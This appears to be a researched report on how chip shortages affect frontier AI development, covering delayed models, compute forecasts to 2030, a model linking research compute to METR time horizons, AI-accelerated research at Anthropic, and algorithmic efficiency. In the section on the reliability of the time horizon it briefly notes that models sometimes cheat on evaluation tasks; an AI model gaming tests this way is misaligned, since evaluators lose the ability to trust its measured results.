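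Academic researchers have less money than AI companies and cannot borrow against future sales. The main American programme that gives them compute, the National AI Research Resource, received $30 million to continue through the 2026 fiscal year. The largest cloud companies planned about $690 billion of capital spending in the same year, roughly 23,000 times as much, CNAS calculates. The programme's whole budget would rent about 2,000 H100s for a year at October 2025 prices, but fewer than 1,200 at late November 2026 prices. CNAS warns that researchers risk being priced out and wants Congress to increase the programme's funding, though it bases this on budgets and prices, not on a count of projects that researchers had to abandon.

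## Whether chip shortages have delayed frontier models

An AI company that can't get all the chips it wants can usually still train its next model, but more slowly. A training run lasts

total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose a company needs 10^26 FLOP and has 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent utilisation. Companies often train with 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 does about 10^15 FLOP per second, half its 8-bit speed. The run then takes

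10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. With half as many chips, it takes 58 days.

If the missing chips arrive late, rather than never, the company loses less time. It can start with 50,000 chips, add the other 50,000 after 30 days and finish on day 44, about two weeks behind schedule. A large laboratory may lose less than that, because 100,000 H100s are a small share of its compute. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, they were about 6 percent.

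### Lost experiments and late clusters

A shortage can delay the research before the final training run much more than the run itself. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and similar work as on final runs. At that ratio, the experiments behind a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 260 days on 100,000 H100s and 520 days on 50,000. Halving the number of chips would add a month to the final run and almost nine months to the research.

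Nine months is an upper limit on the delay, because researchers would skip the least promising experiments and also need time to study their results. But skipping experiments can make the next model worse, and if the company still releases it on the planned date, outsiders can't see that the shortage did any harm.

A company may have to wait for a new cluster, a group of chips connected closely enough to train one model, before it can train a much larger model. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 289 days on 100,000 H100s and 58 days on 500,000. A company that expects the larger cluster within 231 days therefore finishes sooner by waiting for it. If the cluster then arrives three months late, the model is delayed by about as long.

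### Cases from 2023 to 2026

Reports of delays often mix up three effects of a chip shortage. A shortage can delay training, so a company finishes a model late. It can delay release, so customers wait for a finished model. It can also restrict use, so only some customers get a model or feature. Delayed training slows AI development most directly.

The table leaves out Chinese laboratories, because export controls also limit their chips.

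| Case | Plan | Outcome | Stated cause | Who gave the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window | OpenAI announced it in March 2023 | Few users had it by June 2023 | Lack of GPUs | A participant in a private meeting with Sam Altman |
| Grok 2 | xAI would finish training by May 2024 | xAI released it in August 2024 | Lack of chips | Elon Musk, in an interview |
| GPT-4.5 | Plus and Pro subscribers would get it together in February 2025 | Plus subscribers waited about a week longer | Lack of GPUs | Altman, in a public post |
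| Claude Mythos | No public date | Only selected partners got it in April 2026 | Safety | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Google would release it in June 2026 | Still unreleased in early September 2026 | Weak performance, especially in coding | Press reports |

### Restricted use and delayed release

The evidence for the 2023 case is second-hand. Raza Habib, who ran the London start-up Humanloop, wrote a blog post about a private meeting between Altman and about 20 developers and founders. *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023) reports that the post was later taken down at OpenAI's request. According to Habib, Altman said that a lack of GPUs was delaying OpenAI's short-term plans, making its services slower and less reliable, and keeping most customers from using a longer context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). OpenAI introduced a 128,000-token window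 in November 2023, so this restriction lasted for months. The problems Habib described affected OpenAI's products more than its training runs.

The GPT-4.5 case is better documented, because Altman described it himself. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model to both groups of subscribers, but a shortage of GPUs forced it to start with those paying $200 a month. OpenAI expected thousands more GPUs within a week. The model was already finished, so the shortage delayed its release to some customers and not its training. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 had also disappointed OpenAI because it never showed the broad leap in performance the company had hoped for.

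More companies complained of shortages in late 2025 and 2026. CNAS lists 16 statements about supply that executives at AI and chip companies made between October 2025 and April 2026. Only Altman said that his company, OpenAI, had new models it could not offer, and none of the executives mentioned a late training run. Most of them talked about demand or sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI and Anthropic would earn four times as much revenue with twice the compute, though he has an interest in selling it to them. Executives have little reason to tell investors that their research is behind schedule, so their silence on training is only weak evidence that it was on time.

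Anthropic said it limited the release of Mythos purely for safety, but some sceptics suspected that the company could not handle the extra demand, according to *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026). OpenAI encouraged this suspicion by telling its investors in a note that it had added computing capacity faster than Anthropic, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported. In the same note, OpenAI cited the analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that a lack of compute may have influenced the Mythos decision, according to The Edge Singapore.

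OpenAI competes with Anthropic and was trying to persuade its own investors, so its note is poor evidence of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic had trouble keeping its services online in those months, which makes a shortage plausible. But it could have dealt with a shortage through high prices or tight usage limits, without choosing its customers one by one. Safety and scarce compute may both have played a part.

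Companies can also protect a model from the chip shortage by giving up other work. Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* says OpenAI closed Sora because it wanted to use the compute elsewhere, and argues that the shortage is making companies focus.

### Delayed training

The clearest case of a chip shortage holding back training is xAI's Grok 2. In April 2024, Musk said that a lack of advanced chips was hampering the model's training, according to KSL's *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human*. Oracle, the cloud company that rented xAI much of its compute, had also described a shortage a month earlier. Its chairman, Larry Ellison, said xAI wanted "a lot more GPUs than we gave them", Data Center Dynamics reported.

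Musk said Grok 2 took about 20,000 H100s to train and Grok 3 would need 100,000. The run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example would take 145 days on 20,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's own data centre, Colossus 1, reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in early September 2024, and xAI released Grok 3 the following February. If xAI had had that many chips in April 2024, and its researchers had been ready to train Grok 3, it might have finished the model up to five months sooner. The field as a whole probably lost less time, because other companies were using the chips that xAI could not get.

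Nvidia also delayed its Blackwell chips in 2024. It told investors in August that it had changed part of the design to raise the yield and would start increasing production around the end of the year. Press reports put the delay at three months or more. The delay is hard to link to any particular model, because customers could still buy the previous generation of chips and the largest AI data centre doubled in size between September 2024 and February 2025. Laboratories probably had less compute in early 2025 than they would have had without the delay, so they may have run fewer experiments.

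xAI's missed launch date for Grok 5 in 2025 is harder to blame on a chip shortage. R&D World reported that xAI had planned to launch the model by the end of that year, and described rumours of a release in early 2026. xAI was to train it at its new site, Colossus 2, which by October 2025 had computing power equal to about 280,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Electricity may have been a tighter limit there. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that xAI's supplier had about 460 megawatts of gas turbines running or under construction for xAI, and did not expect to have more than 1,100 megawatts until the second quarter of 2027.

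xAI also had chips to spare. Grok was using only 11 percent of the computing power at Colossus 1 when Anthropic agreed to rent the site in May 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026). Anthropic was limiting its customers' use at the time. At least part of its shortage therefore came from how companies had divided up the existing chips, and the rental deal eased it before any factory made more.

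A lack of compute could have contributed to the delay of Google's flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, even though the delay looks like a technical failure. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised the model for June 2026. In July, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google was holding it back to improve its capabilities, particularly in coding. Google had discarded some internal versions, and by September it had released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days but not the flagship, according to Fortune (2026). Google evidently had enough compute to keep releasing models.

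SemiAnalysis reports that the Gemini team and Google's cloud business had fought over compute, and argues that the cloud business won. If the Gemini team could run fewer experiments as a result, the lack of compute may have made the model weaker and therefore late. Even so, Google chose to give the chips to paying customers, some of whom develop AI models themselves. SemiAnalysis is also inferring the effect of the dispute, since the direct reports are about poor performance.

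A training run may be delayed for reasons unrelated to chips. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment.

### Growth of the largest sites and training runs

The largest data centres have kept growing, which they might not have done if chip shortages had seriously held back large training runs. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. It estimated each site's capacity mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements, then fitted an exponential trend to the ten occasions when a site set a new record. To test the result, it randomly varied the sizes and dates 1,000 times, and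 in 90 percent of these simulations capacity grew by a factor of between 2.3 and 5.1 a year.

An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019. Growth since 2024 has therefore been about as fast as before, and possibly faster.

The table shows how much training some of Epoch AI's record sites could each do in 90 days at the speed and utilisation assumed above.

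| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | 9 × 10^26 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | 2.0 million | 6.2 × 10^27 |
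| January 2028 (projected) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | 1.2 × 10^28 |

These records are weak evidence against a worldwide shortage. The largest site at the end of 2025 held only about 2 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, so a company could keep setting records by gathering more of its chips in one place. The owner of a record site may also divide it among many jobs, or connect several sites for one large run, although Epoch AI says connecting sites this way is still uncommon.

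Growth in the size of the largest AI data center is now pausing. Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and its *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the largest in November 2026. If the projections are right, the size of the largest site will grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year between July 2026 and January 2028. The pause is not necessarily due to a chip shortage, because the largest sites also need new buildings and enormous amounts of power.

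Training runs have grown faster than data center sites. CNAS cites a 2024 finding by Epoch AI that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Companies can keep up that pace for a while by giving final training runs a larger share of their compute, even if their total compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI thinks this could sustain fivefold annual growth for another one to two years.

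During a chip shortage, laboratories could continue record-breaking training runs while researchers have less compute for experiments than they would otherwise have had. Suppose a laboratory's research compute triples each year while the compute for its final runs grows fivefold. If final runs start at 10 percent of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, their share reaches 17 percent after one year and 28 percent after two.

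### Forecasts to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the evidence on advanced AI by more than 100 experts. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that chip production is unlikely to stop AI companies from scaling up at current rates before 2030, if investment holds. They think progress could still slow for other reasons, such as shortages of data or energy.

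A rough calculation can test this judgement. It assumes that the largest training run at the end of 2025 used all 470,000 H100-equivalents at the largest site, and that later runs last equally long. If training compute grows fourfold each year, the largest run at the end of 2029 will need 120 million H100-equivalents. If it grows fivefold each year, the run will need 294 million. The table compares these numbers with the world's stock, which was 20 million at the end of 2025, including 13.3 million added that year.

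| Yearly growth of additions | World stock at end of 2029 (millions) | Share needed if runs grow 4× a year | Share needed if runs grow 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 866 | 14% | 34% |
| 2× | 420 | 29% | 70% |
| 1.5× | 183 | 66% | More than the whole stock |
| None | 73 | More than the whole stock | More than the whole stock |

The judgement looks reasonable if chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have since 2024. Even then, one run could need more than OpenAI's whole share of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 10 to 15 percent. The forecast is much easier to meet if the largest run in 2025 used only 100,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers the shares in the top row to 3 and 7 percent. Longer runs would lower them further.

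The shortage of 2026 has not stopped this growth so far. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of the year, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. This total is about half of what all five large designers sold in the third quarter of 2025. The number of chips rose by only about 65 percent, and more powerful chips accounted for the rest of the increase. CNAS's view that chip production became the binding constraint in 2026 is compatible with the forecast, because limited production can keep growth below what companies would pay for without stopping it.

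Chip supply is more likely to fall short before 2028, because most of the factories that chipmakers began planning in 2026 will not add much output until then. If the compute added each year grew only 1.5 times a year in 2026 and 2027, the world would have 70 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, compared with 137 million at the present rate of growth. Large training runs could still grow fourfold a year by taking a larger share of compute, which would leave less for experiments and customers.

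Longer waits for new compute could slow the growth of laboratories' compute even if chip factories keep expanding. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds a year to the time needed to obtain new compute. A laboratory that triples its compute every year takes about 2.1 years to increase it tenfold. The extra year raises this to 3.1 years and cuts yearly growth from 3 times to about 2.1 times. Epoch AI expects such delays to reduce the compute available for experiments and, eventually, to slow the growth of training runs.

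## How much slower compute growth would slow AI progress

If chip production grows more slowly, AI laboratories will have less compute for research than they would otherwise have had. To estimate how much this would slow progress, researchers need a measure of AI capability and a rule that links it to compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived a rule in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete.

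### Measuring capability by task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80 percent horizon is shorter, because the model has to succeed four times out of five.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, which METR (2026) explains in a post on its modelling choices. The curve can be written as

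chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/b). With h at 12 hours and b at 0.6, for instance, it is about 1.2 hours.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The human times come from people new to the task, much like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who already knows the project would be quicker.

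The table shows how far the horizon has risen. Epoch AI compiled all the figures except the last, which METR measured on a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
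| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

### From research compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start from the observation that, up to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months and the compute that laboratories used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. "Growth rate" here means the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm, so something that quadruples every year has twice the growth rate of something that doubles.

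The first step of the model says that the time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. An algorithm that is twice as efficient has the same effect as twice the compute. If 1 percent more training compute raises the horizon by γ percent, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

The second step explains where better algorithms come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, which use experimental compute, E. The model uses a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

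growth of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β.

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much more progress extra experiments bring, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. For algorithms to keep improving at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. That happens when

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E.

The last step assumes that training and experiments each take a fixed share of total research compute, R, so that all three grow at the same rate. Substituting the second result into the first gives

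growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R.

Since Y and R both grew steadily, γ must have been roughly constant. The time horizon's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of the growth rate of research compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β, which makes the multiple about 0.9. In OpenAI's data for 2018 to 2025, the two growth rates were nearly equal, so the multiple was close to 1.

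### What slower growth does to the doubling time

If research compute grows at half its former rate, a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months. The multiple in the table is set at 1, so that compute growth of 3.3 times a year produces the seven-month doubling. The last column gives the time needed to go from one-day tasks (8 hours) to one-month tasks (167 working hours).

| Yearly growth of research compute | Doubling time of the horizon (months) | From one-day to one-month tasks (years) |
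|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| 2.5× | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| 2× | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| 1.82× (half the original growth rate) | 13.9 | 5.1 |
| 1.5× | 20.5 | 7.5 |

The first two rows match the growth of world chip sales since 2022 and since 2024. But the leading labs have so far avoided that slowdown by taking a larger share of the chips.

The rule describes the long-run pace of progress. A short shortage slows progress less, because algorithms at first keep improving faster than the new rate of compute growth can sustain. If λ is 1 and compute growth halves from 3.3 to 1.82 times a year, only about three-fifths of the eventual slowdown in algorithmic progress has happened after one year. In the model, algorithms would keep improving even if research compute stopped growing, but more and more slowly as the easier ideas ran out.

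### The check on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so algorithmic efficiency stays about the same within a family while training compute varies. If the model is right, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give straight lines with the same slope for both families.

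They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. Together, these gave 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation.

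The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text, so the largest had little text for its size and got less out of its compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have produced an equally good result. The R-squared rose to 0.949. The estimated slope of 0.454 means ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

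This is reasonable support for the first step, although it rests on two families and some flattening remained. It provides no evidence on the second step, in which experiments produce better algorithms. That step accounts for almost half the effect of a compute slowdown, by the estimates above. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

### Forecasts under OpenAI's spending plans

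Whitfill and colleagues based their forecasts on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Under this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

With slower compute growth, AI would be able to do one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. The delay would be seven years for one-month tasks at 80 percent reliability, but only about two years for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability.

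The delays get longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. If growth falls to a fraction r of its old rate, the delay is

(years between the slowdown and the milestone on the old trend) × (1 ÷ r − 1).

If growth falls to half its old rate, the time left to reach each milestone doubles, so a milestone that was due four years after the slowdown began arrives four years late. The 80 percent horizon is shorter than the 50 percent horizon when the slowdown begins, so it has further to go to reach a given length and is delayed more.

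The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data could mean much longer delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let the benefit of extra compute shrink as compute grows, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. If extra compute instead becomes more valuable over time, their main forecasts overstate the delay.

These forecasts are based on OpenAI's compute alone. If only OpenAI's compute growth slowed, its rivals could keep advancing and OpenAI could adopt some of their methods, so the most capable models would probably be delayed less than the forecasts suggest. The forecasts apply better to a worldwide shortage, which would leave all the leading laboratories with less compute for experiments.

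### The acceleration since 2024

Recent data weaken the assumption that AI capabilities have grown at a steady rate. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that, a speed-up with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times. METR's time horizon also began to grow about 40 percent faster in October 2024.

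Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the index, METR's horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit gave reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, a separate trend two to three times as steep as the trend for other models. The fourth measure, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

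Estimates of the horizon's doubling time have fallen too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that by October 2026, METR's estimate for the period since 2023 was about 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158.

Growth in compute does not explain the acceleration in AI progress well. World chip sales have grown more slowly since 2024 than during the surge of 2023, and OpenAI's data centre power grew at about the same rate in 2024 and 2025, roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which an AI model improves by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. If laboratories gained a temporary boost by moving compute into a neglected method,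 progress could slow again even with plenty of chips. But if the method has made each extra unit of compute more useful, a chip shortage would now slow progress more than the 2025 model implies.

If the proportional rule still holds at the faster pace, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from 129 to 258 days, or about eight and a half months. Progress would return to roughly its pace before the acceleration.

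The faster trend also changes the forecast dates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, and reaching one-month tasks would take another 3.8 doublings. If each doubling takes 129 days, AI would reach one-month tasks in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. At 80 percent reliability, where the horizon starts at 1.2 hours, it would reach them in about August 2028. Most of the seven-year delay would disappear, because most of the progress would come before the slowdown. A chip shortage in 2026 and 2027 would therefore matter more for these milestones than one at the end of the decade.

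### Adding researchers to the model

The basic model has no separate place for researchers, because it assumes that a lack of experiments limits new algorithms more than a lack of people does. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour, L, with a weight α. They replace E in the second step with E^(1−α) × L^α, which gives

growth of Y = γ × [(1 + (1 − α)(λ ÷ β)) × growth of R + α(λ ÷ β) × growth of L].

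They set α at 0.67, an earlier estimate for OpenAI, and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 each year. Under these assumptions, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. If the company also hires more slowly because it has less money to invest in people and chips, the cut is close to 50 percent.

Labour makes little difference here because staff numbers grow slowly, but AI agents that do research could make effective labour grow much faster. The next table applies the formula to that case, starting from compute growth of 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the loss with ordinary hiring is 42 percent, slightly below the published figure. A pace of 1 is the horizon's growth rate with ordinary hiring and no compute slowdown.

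| Yearly growth of research labour | Pace without a compute slowdown | Pace if compute growth halves | Share of progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.00 | 0.58 | 42% |
| 3× | 1.21 | 0.79 | 35% |
| 10× | 1.62 | 1.20 | 26% |

If labour grew tenfold a year, progress would be faster than today's baseline even after compute growth slowed. But the slowdown reduces progress by 0.42 of the original pace in every row. Extra labour can make up for the lost progress if it can substitute for experiments, but the same labour with more chips would still produce faster progress.

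### Evidence from Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence that AI has begun to multiply research labour. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

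*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) roughly estimates that such a speed-up would require a tenfold increase in labour, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported informally. Labour has to increase by much more than progress does because it is only one input to better algorithms, which are themselves only one input to capability.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that because compute growth had not accelerated in this period, the result rules out the view that labour achieves little without more compute. The basic model of Whitfill and colleagues would also have predicted no lasting speed-up, and the version with labour fits the result better.

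However, outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speed-up was also only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Anthropic was also buying compute quickly throughout the period, so the assessment is evidence that more labour can speed up research while compute is growing. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if compute growth slowed.

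### Progress through software alone

The model also excludes a software-only singularity, in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI, and progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts would stop applying if this happened.

Whether AI can accelerate its own progress without more compute depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. Progress accelerates if a 10 percent improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of more than 10 percent. If the further improvement is smaller than that, the gains shrink with each round until more compute arrives.

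*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson became moderately more confident that self-sustaining acceleration is possible, but still thinks a lack of compute could stop it later. Researchers may run out of experiments they have enough compute to run, and some better algorithms may work only at scales that nobody has reached. Even without self-sustaining acceleration, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

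How much a limited chip supply would slow AI progress depends mainly on when AI research is automated. Before then, slower compute growth would prevent a large share of progress. If automation starts a self-sustaining acceleration, the chips already installed could support rapid progress for some time, so restricting new production would do less to slow it.

### How reliable the time horizon is

All the dates above depend on a measure that has become less precise as models improve. In March 2026, METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its estimates for individual models were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Models also sometimes cheat, and Metavert reports that reviewers rejected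 at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

The doubling time is more reliable than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. That supports using the trend to study compute slowdowns, since the proportional rule needs only growth rates. A factor-of-two error in the starting horizon also shifts the milestone dates by only one doubling time, or about four months at the recent pace.

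The same proportional increase in task length may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and the end of 2024, so the trend probably overstates their progress in those years. This does not explain the rapid growth since then, which was on longer tasks.

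The measure also overstates what AI can do in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or almost two years at the recent pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than the extrapolation, so AI may be able to do one-month tasks in METR's tests much more than two years before it can do a month's work at OpenAI.

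METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report continued rapid gains that are getting harder to measure. Models did worse at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The evidence linking compute to the time horizon comes mostly from tasks a computer can grade, so it is still unknown how strongly progress in research judgement depends on compute. That skill could determine how much AI speeds up its own development.

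## How far better algorithms make up for missing chips

A better algorithm lets a laboratory train an equally capable model with less compute, so its effect is similar to that of extra chips. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

If a laboratory trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and its methods are six times as efficient as last year's, the model is as good as one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP would have been a year ago.

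Better algorithms help more in a chip shortage if efficiency rises quickly and would keep rising when researchers have fewer chips for experiments. In their time horizon model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that when compute growth slows, algorithmic progress eventually slows in proportion, but other researchers think this progress depends less on chips.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

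Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They scored 179 models with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, though on a different scale, and then separated the effect of algorithms from that of compute in three steps:

1. They took three families of Meta's Llama models and, like Whitfill and colleagues, compared models within each family. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units when the natural logarithm of training compute rose by 1.
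2. They used this slope to subtract the effect of compute from the scores of leading models. The remainder, which they attribute to better algorithms, rose by 0.297 units a year.
3. To gain 0.297 units from compute alone, a laboratory would need e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, times as much of it.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year in total, so algorithms contributed slightly more than half of the progress.

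The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a 50-fold gain a year. It is four to five times a year using the two older Llama families and 20 times using Llama 3.1. Extra compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the method attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and trust the Llama 3.1 figure less. A lack of training text probably held back the largest Llama 3.1 model, which may partly explain the difference.

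*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists other estimates of algorithmic progress. One is 3x a year for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Two others, 3.5x and 10x a year, cover training as a whole.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published a much higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates yearly gains of 16 to 60 times between 2023 and 2025. It measures how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less compute. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models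 could easily match them with less. The high figure is therefore more useful for predicting how fast other companies can catch up than how fast the frontier advances.

### Slower chip growth with steady algorithmic progress

The table shows how effective compute grows if algorithms keep improving at a fixed rate and training compute grows as fast as the supply of chips. It compares the sixfold estimate with the older threefold estimate.

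| Yearly growth of physical compute | Growth of effective compute, algorithms 6× a year | Years to a 1,000-fold increase | Growth of effective compute, algorithms 3× a year | Years to a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 19.8× | 2.3 | 9.9× | 3.0 |
| 2.5× | 15× | 2.6 | 7.5× | 3.4 |
| 1.5× | 9× | 3.1 | 4.5× | 4.6 |
| None | 6× | 3.9 | 3× | 6.3 |

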